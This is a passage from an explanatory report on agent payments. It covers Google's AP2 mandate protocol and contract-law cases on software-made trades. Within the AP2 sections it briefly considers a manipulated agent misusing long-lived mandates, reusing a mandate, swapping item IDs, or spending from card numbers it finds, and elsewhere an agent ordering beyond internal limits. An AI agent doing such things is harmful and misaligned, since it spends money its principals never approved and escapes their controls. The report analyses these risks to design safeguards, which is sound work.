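A hash connects the two. It is a short string that a program computes from a document, and any change to the document produces a different string. The merchant first signs the basket, which gives a signed document J. The agent's software then computes

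h = SHA-256(J)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The checkout mandate contains h as its `checkout_hash`, and the payment mandate contains the same value as its `transaction_id`. If an attacker steals a payment mandate for an $11,500 software renewal and tries to pay for laptops with it, the laptop basket has a different hash and the processor has to refuse.

The payment companies can therefore check that a payment belongs to a basket without seeing the items. They could try to guess the contents by hashing every likely basket and comparing the results. To prevent this, AP2 requires a type of signature with a random element, so two identical baskets have different hashes.

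### Buying with and without a person present

When a person is present, the trusted surface shows the final basket and the payment, and the person approves both, for example with a fingerprint. The two mandates carry the person's signature and are "closed", meaning they apply to one purchase. The agent takes the payment mandate to the credential provider, receives a payment token, and gives the merchant the token and the checkout mandate. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose, since a person sees the final price either way.

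The mode without a person present is more of a departure. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payments* (2026) contrasts AP2 with an earlier web standard, secure payment confirmation, which relies on the user staying in the session. In AP2 the person can sign limits in advance and leave:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One lists the permitted merchants and items, and the other sets limits on payees, amounts and dates. Both contain the agent's public key.
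2. The trusted surface shows them to the person, who signs.
3. Later, the agent builds a basket and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent's software drafts closed mandates for that basket and signs them with the private key that matches the public one.
5. The credential provider checks the signatures and every limit on the payment, then releases a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the basket against the closed checkout mandate and every limit on the shopping. It then starts the payment, and the processor checks that the token and the basket match.

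Somebody who copies an open mandate can't use it without the agent's key, whereas the Railway token in the PocketOS case worked for whoever held it. Any party that finds a limit it doesn't recognise must treat the check as failed. A merchant that can't tell whether the basket satisfies the limits can also ask for the person to return and approve the final version.

How well the signature proves that a person agreed depends on whose key made it. In one arrangement, an outside issuer gives the person a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with the person's key. In the other, the agent's provider obtains the person's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key, so a merchant has to trust the provider's claim that the person agreed. AP2 requires the provider to keep this key where the agent cannot access it.

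### Expiry, reuse and receipts

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. In its sample purchase, a pair of limited-edition shoes for $199, the mandate lasts one hour. A company that wants its agent to wait for a good price needs a mandate that lasts for weeks, which would also give a manipulated agent weeks to misuse it. The verification steps in version 0.2 do not check whether the person has withdrawn the mandate since signing it. AP2 advises the agent's provider to give users a way to manage their active mandates, so a user who changes their mind depends largely on that provider.

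An agent that has presented an open mandate may not present it again until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it could use one permission to approve several baskets. The agent's ordinary code must enforce this rule and prevent the model from altering the receipts. The credential provider, the network and the processor may also reject a second use, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so the main defence against a misbehaving agent is the agent provider's own software. The rule also stops the agent from trying again if a receipt is lost, much as KedgeFlow blocks a second attempt after a lost response.

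The merchant issues a receipt for the order, and the processor issues one for the payment. Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding closed mandate. If the company disputes the charge, an investigator can recompute the hash of the basket, confirm that both mandates refer to it, and match each receipt to its mandate. The records show which limits the person signed, which basket the agent chose, and what the merchant accepted.

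A payment company may not have all of this. The merchant and the agent's provider hold the checkout mandate, while the payment side holds the payment mandate. A bank that investigates a complaint may therefore have to ask one of the parties to the dispute for the basket. AP2's developers say an automatic way to request it would be valuable, but version 0.2 doesn't include one.

### A renewal for up to $12,000

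Suppose a company wants its agent to renew a year's licence for its design software with the supplier, Harbour Software, for no more than $12,000 and no later than January 31, 2027. A manager signs an open checkout mandate that permits one merchant, Harbour, and one unit of one item, the annual licence. The manager also signs an open payment mandate. Built from the limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, it would look roughly like this:

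```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "harbour", "name": "Harbour Software" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 1200000 },
    { "type": "payment.execution_date",
      "not_after": "2027-01-31T23:59:59Z" },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "<hash of the open checkout mandate>" }
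  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "<the agent's public key>" },
  "exp": 1801440000
}
```

The `exp` field ends the permission at midnight on January 31. The execution date needs its own limit because the agent could otherwise sign on January 30 for a payment that goes out in March. The maximum is 1,200,000 because AP2 defines this field in cents. The documentation is inconsistent about units. One example of the same field has the value 100.50, and the example of a total budget appears to be in dollars. A developer who confuses cents with dollars could set a limit a hundred times too high.

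The company could instead give the agent a card with a limit of $12,000 a month and no other restriction:

| What the agent tries | Card | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Renew with Harbour for $11,500 on January 20 | Goes through | Goes through |
| Buy a rival product from Cobalt Software for $9,000 | Goes through | Refused, because Cobalt is not a permitted merchant or payee |
| Order Harbour's licence twice in January, at a reduced price of $7,000 | The second order fails | The second order may go through |
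| Renew with Harbour for $11,500 on February 10 | Goes through | Refused, because the mandate has expired |

Two parties can stop the Cobalt purchase. Cobalt should notice that the checkout mandate doesn't name it, and if it ignores this, the credential provider should refuse to release a token for that payee. It makes sense for the agent to have to ask for a new mandate, because changing supplier means moving files and retraining staff. The company may still want to switch, since Cobalt's offer is $2,500 cheaper than the renewal.

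The card protects better against the duplicate order. The mandate's amount range applies to each payment separately, and both $7,000 payments are below the $12,000 maximum. Each basket also contains exactly one permitted licence. The agent's software should refuse to present the mandate again, but if it doesn't, and the payment companies don't use their right to reject the repeat, the company pays $14,000.

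AP2 has a budget limit for this, which works together with a limit on repeated use. A new payment a passes only if

a + S ≤ M

where S is the total of earlier payments under the mandate and M is the budget. With M at $12,000, the first order passes because 7,000 + 0 ≤ 12,000. The second fails because 7,000 + 7,000 = 14,000. Adding the budget also makes the check compulsory, since the credential provider has to evaluate every limit in the mandate, whereas rejecting repeats is optional.

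The budget works only if the credential provider keeps a running total of payments under the mandate. A company should test the second $7,000 order before relying on the budget, or set a monthly limit on the card used for the mandate.

Many card issuers let companies restrict a card to certain merchants or dates, which would stop the Cobalt purchase and the late renewal. But the card would still work for anything Harbour sells. The mandate permits only the annual licence and leaves a signed record of that permission.

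### What a valid mandate leaves open

The largest gap is between the mandate's limits and what the manager meant. The agent drafts the mandate from its interpretation of the manager's request, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should interpret that request. If the agent misreads it, only the manager can notice, and the manager might miss the mistake. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. An agent that confused two suppliers with similar names, like Northfield and Northgate, could obtain a valid mandate for the wrong one.

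Item descriptions carry a similar risk. The manager reads a title, such as "Annual licence, 100 users", but the merchant's check compares item IDs. A manipulated agent might pair the right title with the ID of a more expensive product, and the check would not reveal the mismatch.

A limit can also be correct and still produce the wrong result. If sales tax adds 8% to the $11,500 renewal, the total is $12,420 and the purchase fails, even if the manager was thinking of the price before tax. That error is harmless, but others would cost money. The standard limits on a checkout cover merchants and items, but not contract terms. If Harbour's licence renews automatically next year at a higher price, the basket still satisfies the mandate as long as the item ID is the same. AP2 lets anyone define new types of limit, but any party that doesn't recognise one must refuse the purchase. A company's own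 rule on contract length would therefore work only with suppliers that support it.

A purchase can be a poor one even when the mandate matches exactly what the manager meant. The company may have 60 people using software it licenses for 100, or Harbour may have been willing to accept $9,500. AP2 limits the loss from a manipulated or careless agent to what the mandate permits, which here is still $12,000. Helpfully, the price ceiling is in the payment mandate, which the merchant doesn't need to see. But a supplier that processes its own payments could learn the figure and, though it would be too late to raise this year's price, use it to raise next year's.

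Version 0.2 leaves delegation between agents for later. If the purchasing agent handed the renewal to a specialist agent, the two companies involved would have to agree on their own method. The protocol also sets no procedure for disputes, no period for keeping records and no rule on who bears a loss. Card networks' rules and contract law decide those questions, and the mandates serve only as evidence.

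### What a company has to add

AP2 describes a user with authority over their own money, but an employee spends the company's money under rules that a supplier can't see. If an employee who may approve $5,000 signs a mandate for $12,000, the signature is valid and the mandate can pass every check in AP2. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, from a banking standards group that promotes an alternative, objects that AP2 doesn't record which policy permitted a payment or who approved the mandate. The paper uses the terms of version 0.1, and its claim that there is no evidence to use in a dispute isn't true of version 0.2. But the standard fields still have no place for a company's purchasing policy.

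The natural point to apply such a policy is the trusted surface, because nothing is valid until it obtains a signature. A company's purchasing software could play this role and check three things in ordinary code before it lets anyone sign:

- An approved purchase order exists, and the supplier, item, quantity and maximum price in the mandate match it. This would also have caught the invoice agent's unordered subscription renewal.
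- The person signing may approve that amount. For $12,000, the software might require the head of the department.
- The person signing is not the one who requested the purchase or added the supplier to the company's records.

The first check leaves little to the agent's interpretation, because the limits come from an order that people have already agreed to. Merchants and payment companies would also have to trust this software's signatures, either through a credential from an issuer they accept or because they trust the company itself.

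Companies normally also compare an invoice with the purchase order and with what arrived before they pay. A payment made at checkout leaves no time for this. Suppose the company pays Harbour $11,500 for 100 users and the supplier activates only 80 accounts. When someone later checks the delivery, the company has to reclaim the $2,300 it is owed instead of withholding it. For larger purchases, it would be safer to let the agent place the order and to pay the invoice later through the usual process. A mandate can set a later payment date, but the company still has to make the payment depend on a check of the delivery.

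Mandates protect only purchases that go through AP2, so a company also has to keep ordinary card details away from the agent. Most online shops accept a card number without a mandate, and an agent that finds a card number in a file or a saved browser profile can use it at a normal checkout to make purchases that nobody approved.

### The FIDO Alliance and Verifiable Intent

Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the contribution on April 28, along with a new working group on how users delegate actions to agents. Google released version 0.2 the same day and listed purchases without a person present among its main additions. A separate payments group at the alliance, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using AP2 as one of two starting points for its own specifications. It may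 change the protocol considerably before it publishes a standard.

The other starting point is Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. It turns a user's authorisation into a signed record that a card issuer, network or merchant can check without access to anyone's private logs. The record links the user to a cryptographic key and includes the limits on the agent. Each party sees only the part it needs.

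Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. Verifiable Intent can also work with other payment protocols. The division between communicating consent and proving it is less clear in practice, because AP2's mandates are themselves signed records that show each party only what it needs. A single format for both would save merchants from checking the same permission twice.

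### Use by late 2026

There is little evidence that companies use AP2 for real purchases. Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, classed adoption as early pilots on July 28, 2026, and had found no verified production deployment by a third party. AP2's sample programs imitate payment providers, so developers can try the protocol without moving money. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online shopping by agents, includes AP2 mandates as an extension that is active only if both the business and the agent's platform support it.

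Agents do buy things for real customers without AP2. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, cites Meta's report that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging more than $200. Birch also notes that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July. Neither report measures the use of AP2.

EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to become the standard, because probably none will. In September Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction. For now, a company whose agent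 buys from many suppliers will probably find that they use several incompatible ways of proving the agent's permission, and that many ask for no proof at all.

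## Quoine v B2C2: who is bound by a program's bad trade

A signed mandate can show what an agent had permission to buy, but whether a bad purchase stands depends on contract law. Singapore's courts faced that question after a program run by B2C2, a trading firm, sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price in April 2017. Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades the next day, and the courts held that it had no right to do so. Neither company's program used AI, but the courts explained how to decide what a company knew when only its software was involved.

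### Thirteen trades in one night

According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the trouble began with a change of passwords. On April 13 Quoine changed the logins for several critical systems but forgot to update its own trading program. That program made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, which ensure that customers can always find someone to trade with. Without a working login, it could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin. The rest happened automatically:

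1. Over six days, the exchange ran short of orders.
2. On April 19 its software calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.
3. B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. With too few to use, it fell back on a price that B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed in advance: 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04.
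4. The exchange matched the orders and settled 13 trades. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, and received about 3,093 bitcoin.

The two customers didn't own that much bitcoin, so their balances fell below zero. Nobody at either company noticed until the next morning.

The trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), lists seven errors and omissions without which Quoine would probably have avoided liability. The exchange had no alert for a failed trading program, no block on abnormal prices and no price range for forced purchases. It also never checked whether customers held the bitcoin it was selling for them. Ordinary software could have provided all four safeguards.

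### Why the reversal was a breach of contract

Under Quoine's terms, an order was "irreversible" once the exchange had filled it. Quoine argued that this bound only its customers, but the courts held that it bound Quoine too.

Quoine also relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website a month earlier, which said it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The courts held that the statement had never become part of the contract, because Quoine hadn't told users it was changing the terms. The Singapore Court of Appeal added that the statement would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered prices the system had miscalculated, and here both sides' orders had worked as designed.

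Quoine therefore had the technical ability to reverse the trades but not the legal right. The reversal was also incomplete, since B2C2's software had already sold just under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. The trial judge declined to order Quoine to return the bitcoin because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of compensation to a later hearing.

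### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was mistake. A contract normally binds someone who entered it by mistake, because the other side needs to be able to rely on it. Singapore law makes two exceptions when only one side is mistaken. If the other side actually knew of a mistake about a basic term, such as the price, there is no contract. If the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably, a court may set the contract aside.

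An earlier Singapore case shows how the first exception works. An employee of an online shop accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from $3,854 to $66, and by the next morning 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Some of the buyers sued for their printers and lost because they had known the price was wrong.

At B2C2, nobody knew about the trades when they happened. The trial judge compared the trading programs to a kitchen blender, which does what it is set to do without understanding why. The programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The judge therefore considered what the programmer knew and intended when writing the relevant code.

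The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed, but it also counted what the programmer learned up to the moment the contract was made. Otherwise, someone who discovered a mistake and let the program keep running to profit from it would escape the rule. The court asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that no one would accept his fallback price except by mistake, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake.

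The courts found that he did not. Boonen needed the software to always have a price to work from, and he wanted to protect B2C2 if the market dried up. He had already lowered the fallback price twice, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. But he hoped to profit if someone did, which the trial judge called opportunistic but not sinister.

Four of the five appeal judges also found that the customers were mistaken about the circumstances of the trades, not the terms. The customers had placed orders to buy at the best available price, and they did, but they wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. Under the first exception, a mistake of that kind does not cancel a contract.

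### The dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the reversal. He proposed asking what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. The answer was obvious here, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave this email little weight because Boonen sent it after the trades.

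Mance thought the use of computers should not stop a court from considering such evidence. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades because the error was fundamental and nobody had argued that correcting it would harm B2C2 or anyone else. The majority replied that the traders had chosen to let algorithms make their contracts and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

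The majority's rule lets traders rely on completed sales, which matters to anyone who has already resold what they bought. But at 250 times the market price, Mance's result seems fairer, and his test is easy to apply. The test would be much harder to apply at 1.3 times the market price, because a reasonable trader might think the buyer had made a bad deal.

### When nobody wrote the agent's choices

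The trial judge left open how the law should treat an AI that could "be said to have a mind of its own". His approach is difficult to apply to an agent built on a language model. The model's developer knows nothing about the particular sale, the company using the agent has written only general instructions, the employee has set a task, and none of them chose the price. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such agents can change strategy as they work and are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt. A court that tries to trace the agent's offer back to a person may therefore find nobody who had that offer in mind.

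The printer sale shows where this matters. Suppose that in some versions an agent sets the price of $66, or another program buys the printers. These are the likely results under the two approaches:

| Who set the price | Who bought | Majority's approach | Mance's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee, by mistake | A person who knew | No contract | No contract |
| An employee, by mistake | A fixed program | The sale stands, unless the programmer meant to exploit such mistakes | The shop can probably cancel |
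| The shop's agent | A person who knew | Uncertain | The shop can probably cancel |
| The shop's agent | Another agent | The sale probably stands | The shop can probably cancel |

The third case is uncertain because no employee got the price wrong. The shop only assumed that its agent would not sell so cheaply, much as Quoine's customers assumed that the exchange would work. One of Andon Labs' shop agents accepted a $1 order for a Tesla Cybertruck, and the customer can hardly have thought the price was right. A court would probably look for a way to release the shop from the sale, but the majority's second reason makes that harder. The judges left open whether the second exception, for unconscionable behaviour, covers such mistaken assumptions.

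In the fourth case, the buyer's instructions could change the result. If the company told its agent to look for pricing errors and order as many items as possible, someone there had such mistakes in mind. A note in the agent's log that the price looked wrong would be weaker evidence of what a person knew, unless an employee read it before the purchase and let the agent continue.

### Statutes on contracts made by software

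In the United States, the main state law on electronic contracts is based on the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's post *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 of the act, which appears in Maine Statutes' *Automated transaction*, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. A company therefore can't escape a purchase merely by showing that nobody approved it.

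Section 10 covers errors but gives companies that use agents only limited help. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The person must report it promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from what they received. This protects a customer who types 100 instead of 10 in a shop with no confirmation page, but not a company whose own agent orders 100 by mistake.

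Under the same section, if two companies have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that company can cancel the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it. A buyer and a supplier could agree, for example, that both will check any order more than twice the usual size. Under section 10, the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake, govern errors that neither rule covers.

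The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. It covers deterministic programs and less predictable ones, including AI. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide, and three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 5:** a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it.
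- **Article 7:** unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.
- **Article 8:** the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Article 8 is optional, and the parties can agree to exclude it. It would resolve the Cybertruck problem fairly well, because the shop could not reasonably have expected such a sale and the customer must have realised this. It would be less useful for ordinary errors, because a company that knows its agent sometimes orders the wrong product may struggle to show that it could not have expected another wrong order. According to the guide, an unexpected action is one the user would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally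 different terms. Overpaying by 10% would probably not meet that test.

If the other party also uses an agent, a court still has to decide what that party should have known at a time when no person was watching. UNCITRAL considered a rule for working out a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user started it, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

### A wrong answer and a completed transaction

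Companies can also be liable when their software only gives information. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

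Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the information its chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Moffatt read the chatbot's answer and decided to buy the tickets, as an employee might act on a read-only assistant's summary. The chatbot itself had not sold the tickets or granted a refund. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless, that relying on the answer was reasonable, and that doing so had cost money.

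B2C2 did not have to prove any of this, because it had a completed trade and a contract that made the trade irreversible. Quoine had to find a legal reason to undo it. Similarly, if Air Canada's chatbot had been able to issue refunds and had paid one by mistake, the airline would have had to try to recover the money. B2C2 also had more at stake. Moffatt recovered only the extra cost of the flights, while B2C2 could claim compensation based on a trade that gave it about 3,080 bitcoin more than its ether was worth.

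### Limits that the seller cannot see

Suppose a furniture maker instructs its purchasing agent never to order more than $5,000 of timber without approval. For months the agent has sent orders to Northfield Timber from the company's account. The company paid for all of them, including some for $20,000 that a manager had approved internally. One day the agent orders $18,000 of oak without approval, and the order looks to Northfield like the earlier ones.

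If an employee had placed the order, the company would probably have to honour it under the rule of apparent authority. In common-law countries, an employer can't rely on a private limit on an employee's authority if its own conduct gave an outsider good reason to believe the employee had that authority. The company set the limit and could have enforced it, whereas Northfield had no way of knowing about it.

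Software is not a legal agent in this sense, so a court might instead treat the order as the company's own, probably with the same result. Under Article 8, Northfield could rely on the order because it had no reason to think the company did not expect it. Northfield's position would be weaker if the order were for 50 times the usual quantity and for delivery to an unfamiliar address.

In Quoine, Mance questioned whether the exchange had ostensible authority, another name for apparent authority, to sell bitcoin that its customers did not own. The court did not decide the point because neither side had explored it.

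A company that wants to enforce its limit against a seller has to tell the seller about it. Its contract with Northfield could make any order above $5,000 valid only with a number issued by the finance department. A signed mandate can serve the same purpose if the seller checks it.

### Agreeing on a right to cancel

Before its agent places any orders, the company can also negotiate a right to cancel them, so that it won't need the seller's consent later. Consumers in the European Union can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but businesses generally have to bargain for a similar right.

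By April 2017, other exchanges had clauses for reversing abnormal trades, and Quoine added one that September. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, the judge said he would have considered the "aberrant value" clause clear enough to enforce if it had been part of the contract. A court can decide how abnormal a price has to be, but a clause with a numerical threshold would leave less to dispute.

An unrestricted right to cancel would be unfair to sellers whose prices change quickly. If the agent orders oak for $12,000 and the market price falls to $11,000 the next day, the company could cancel and buy again at the lower price, at Northfield's expense. So Northfield might allow cancellation only for a fee, or only when the price or quantity is far outside the usual range. It would also want the right to end once it has cut the oak.

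*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for companies that make contracts through software. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the May 28 working draft.

The cancellation period also has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake. Quoine and B2C2 noticed theirs within a day because the sums were enormous. If the furniture maker reviews its agent's orders every Monday, a 48-hour right to cancel an order placed on Tuesday will expire before anyone sees the order. The company needs either a longer cancellation period or a daily review.
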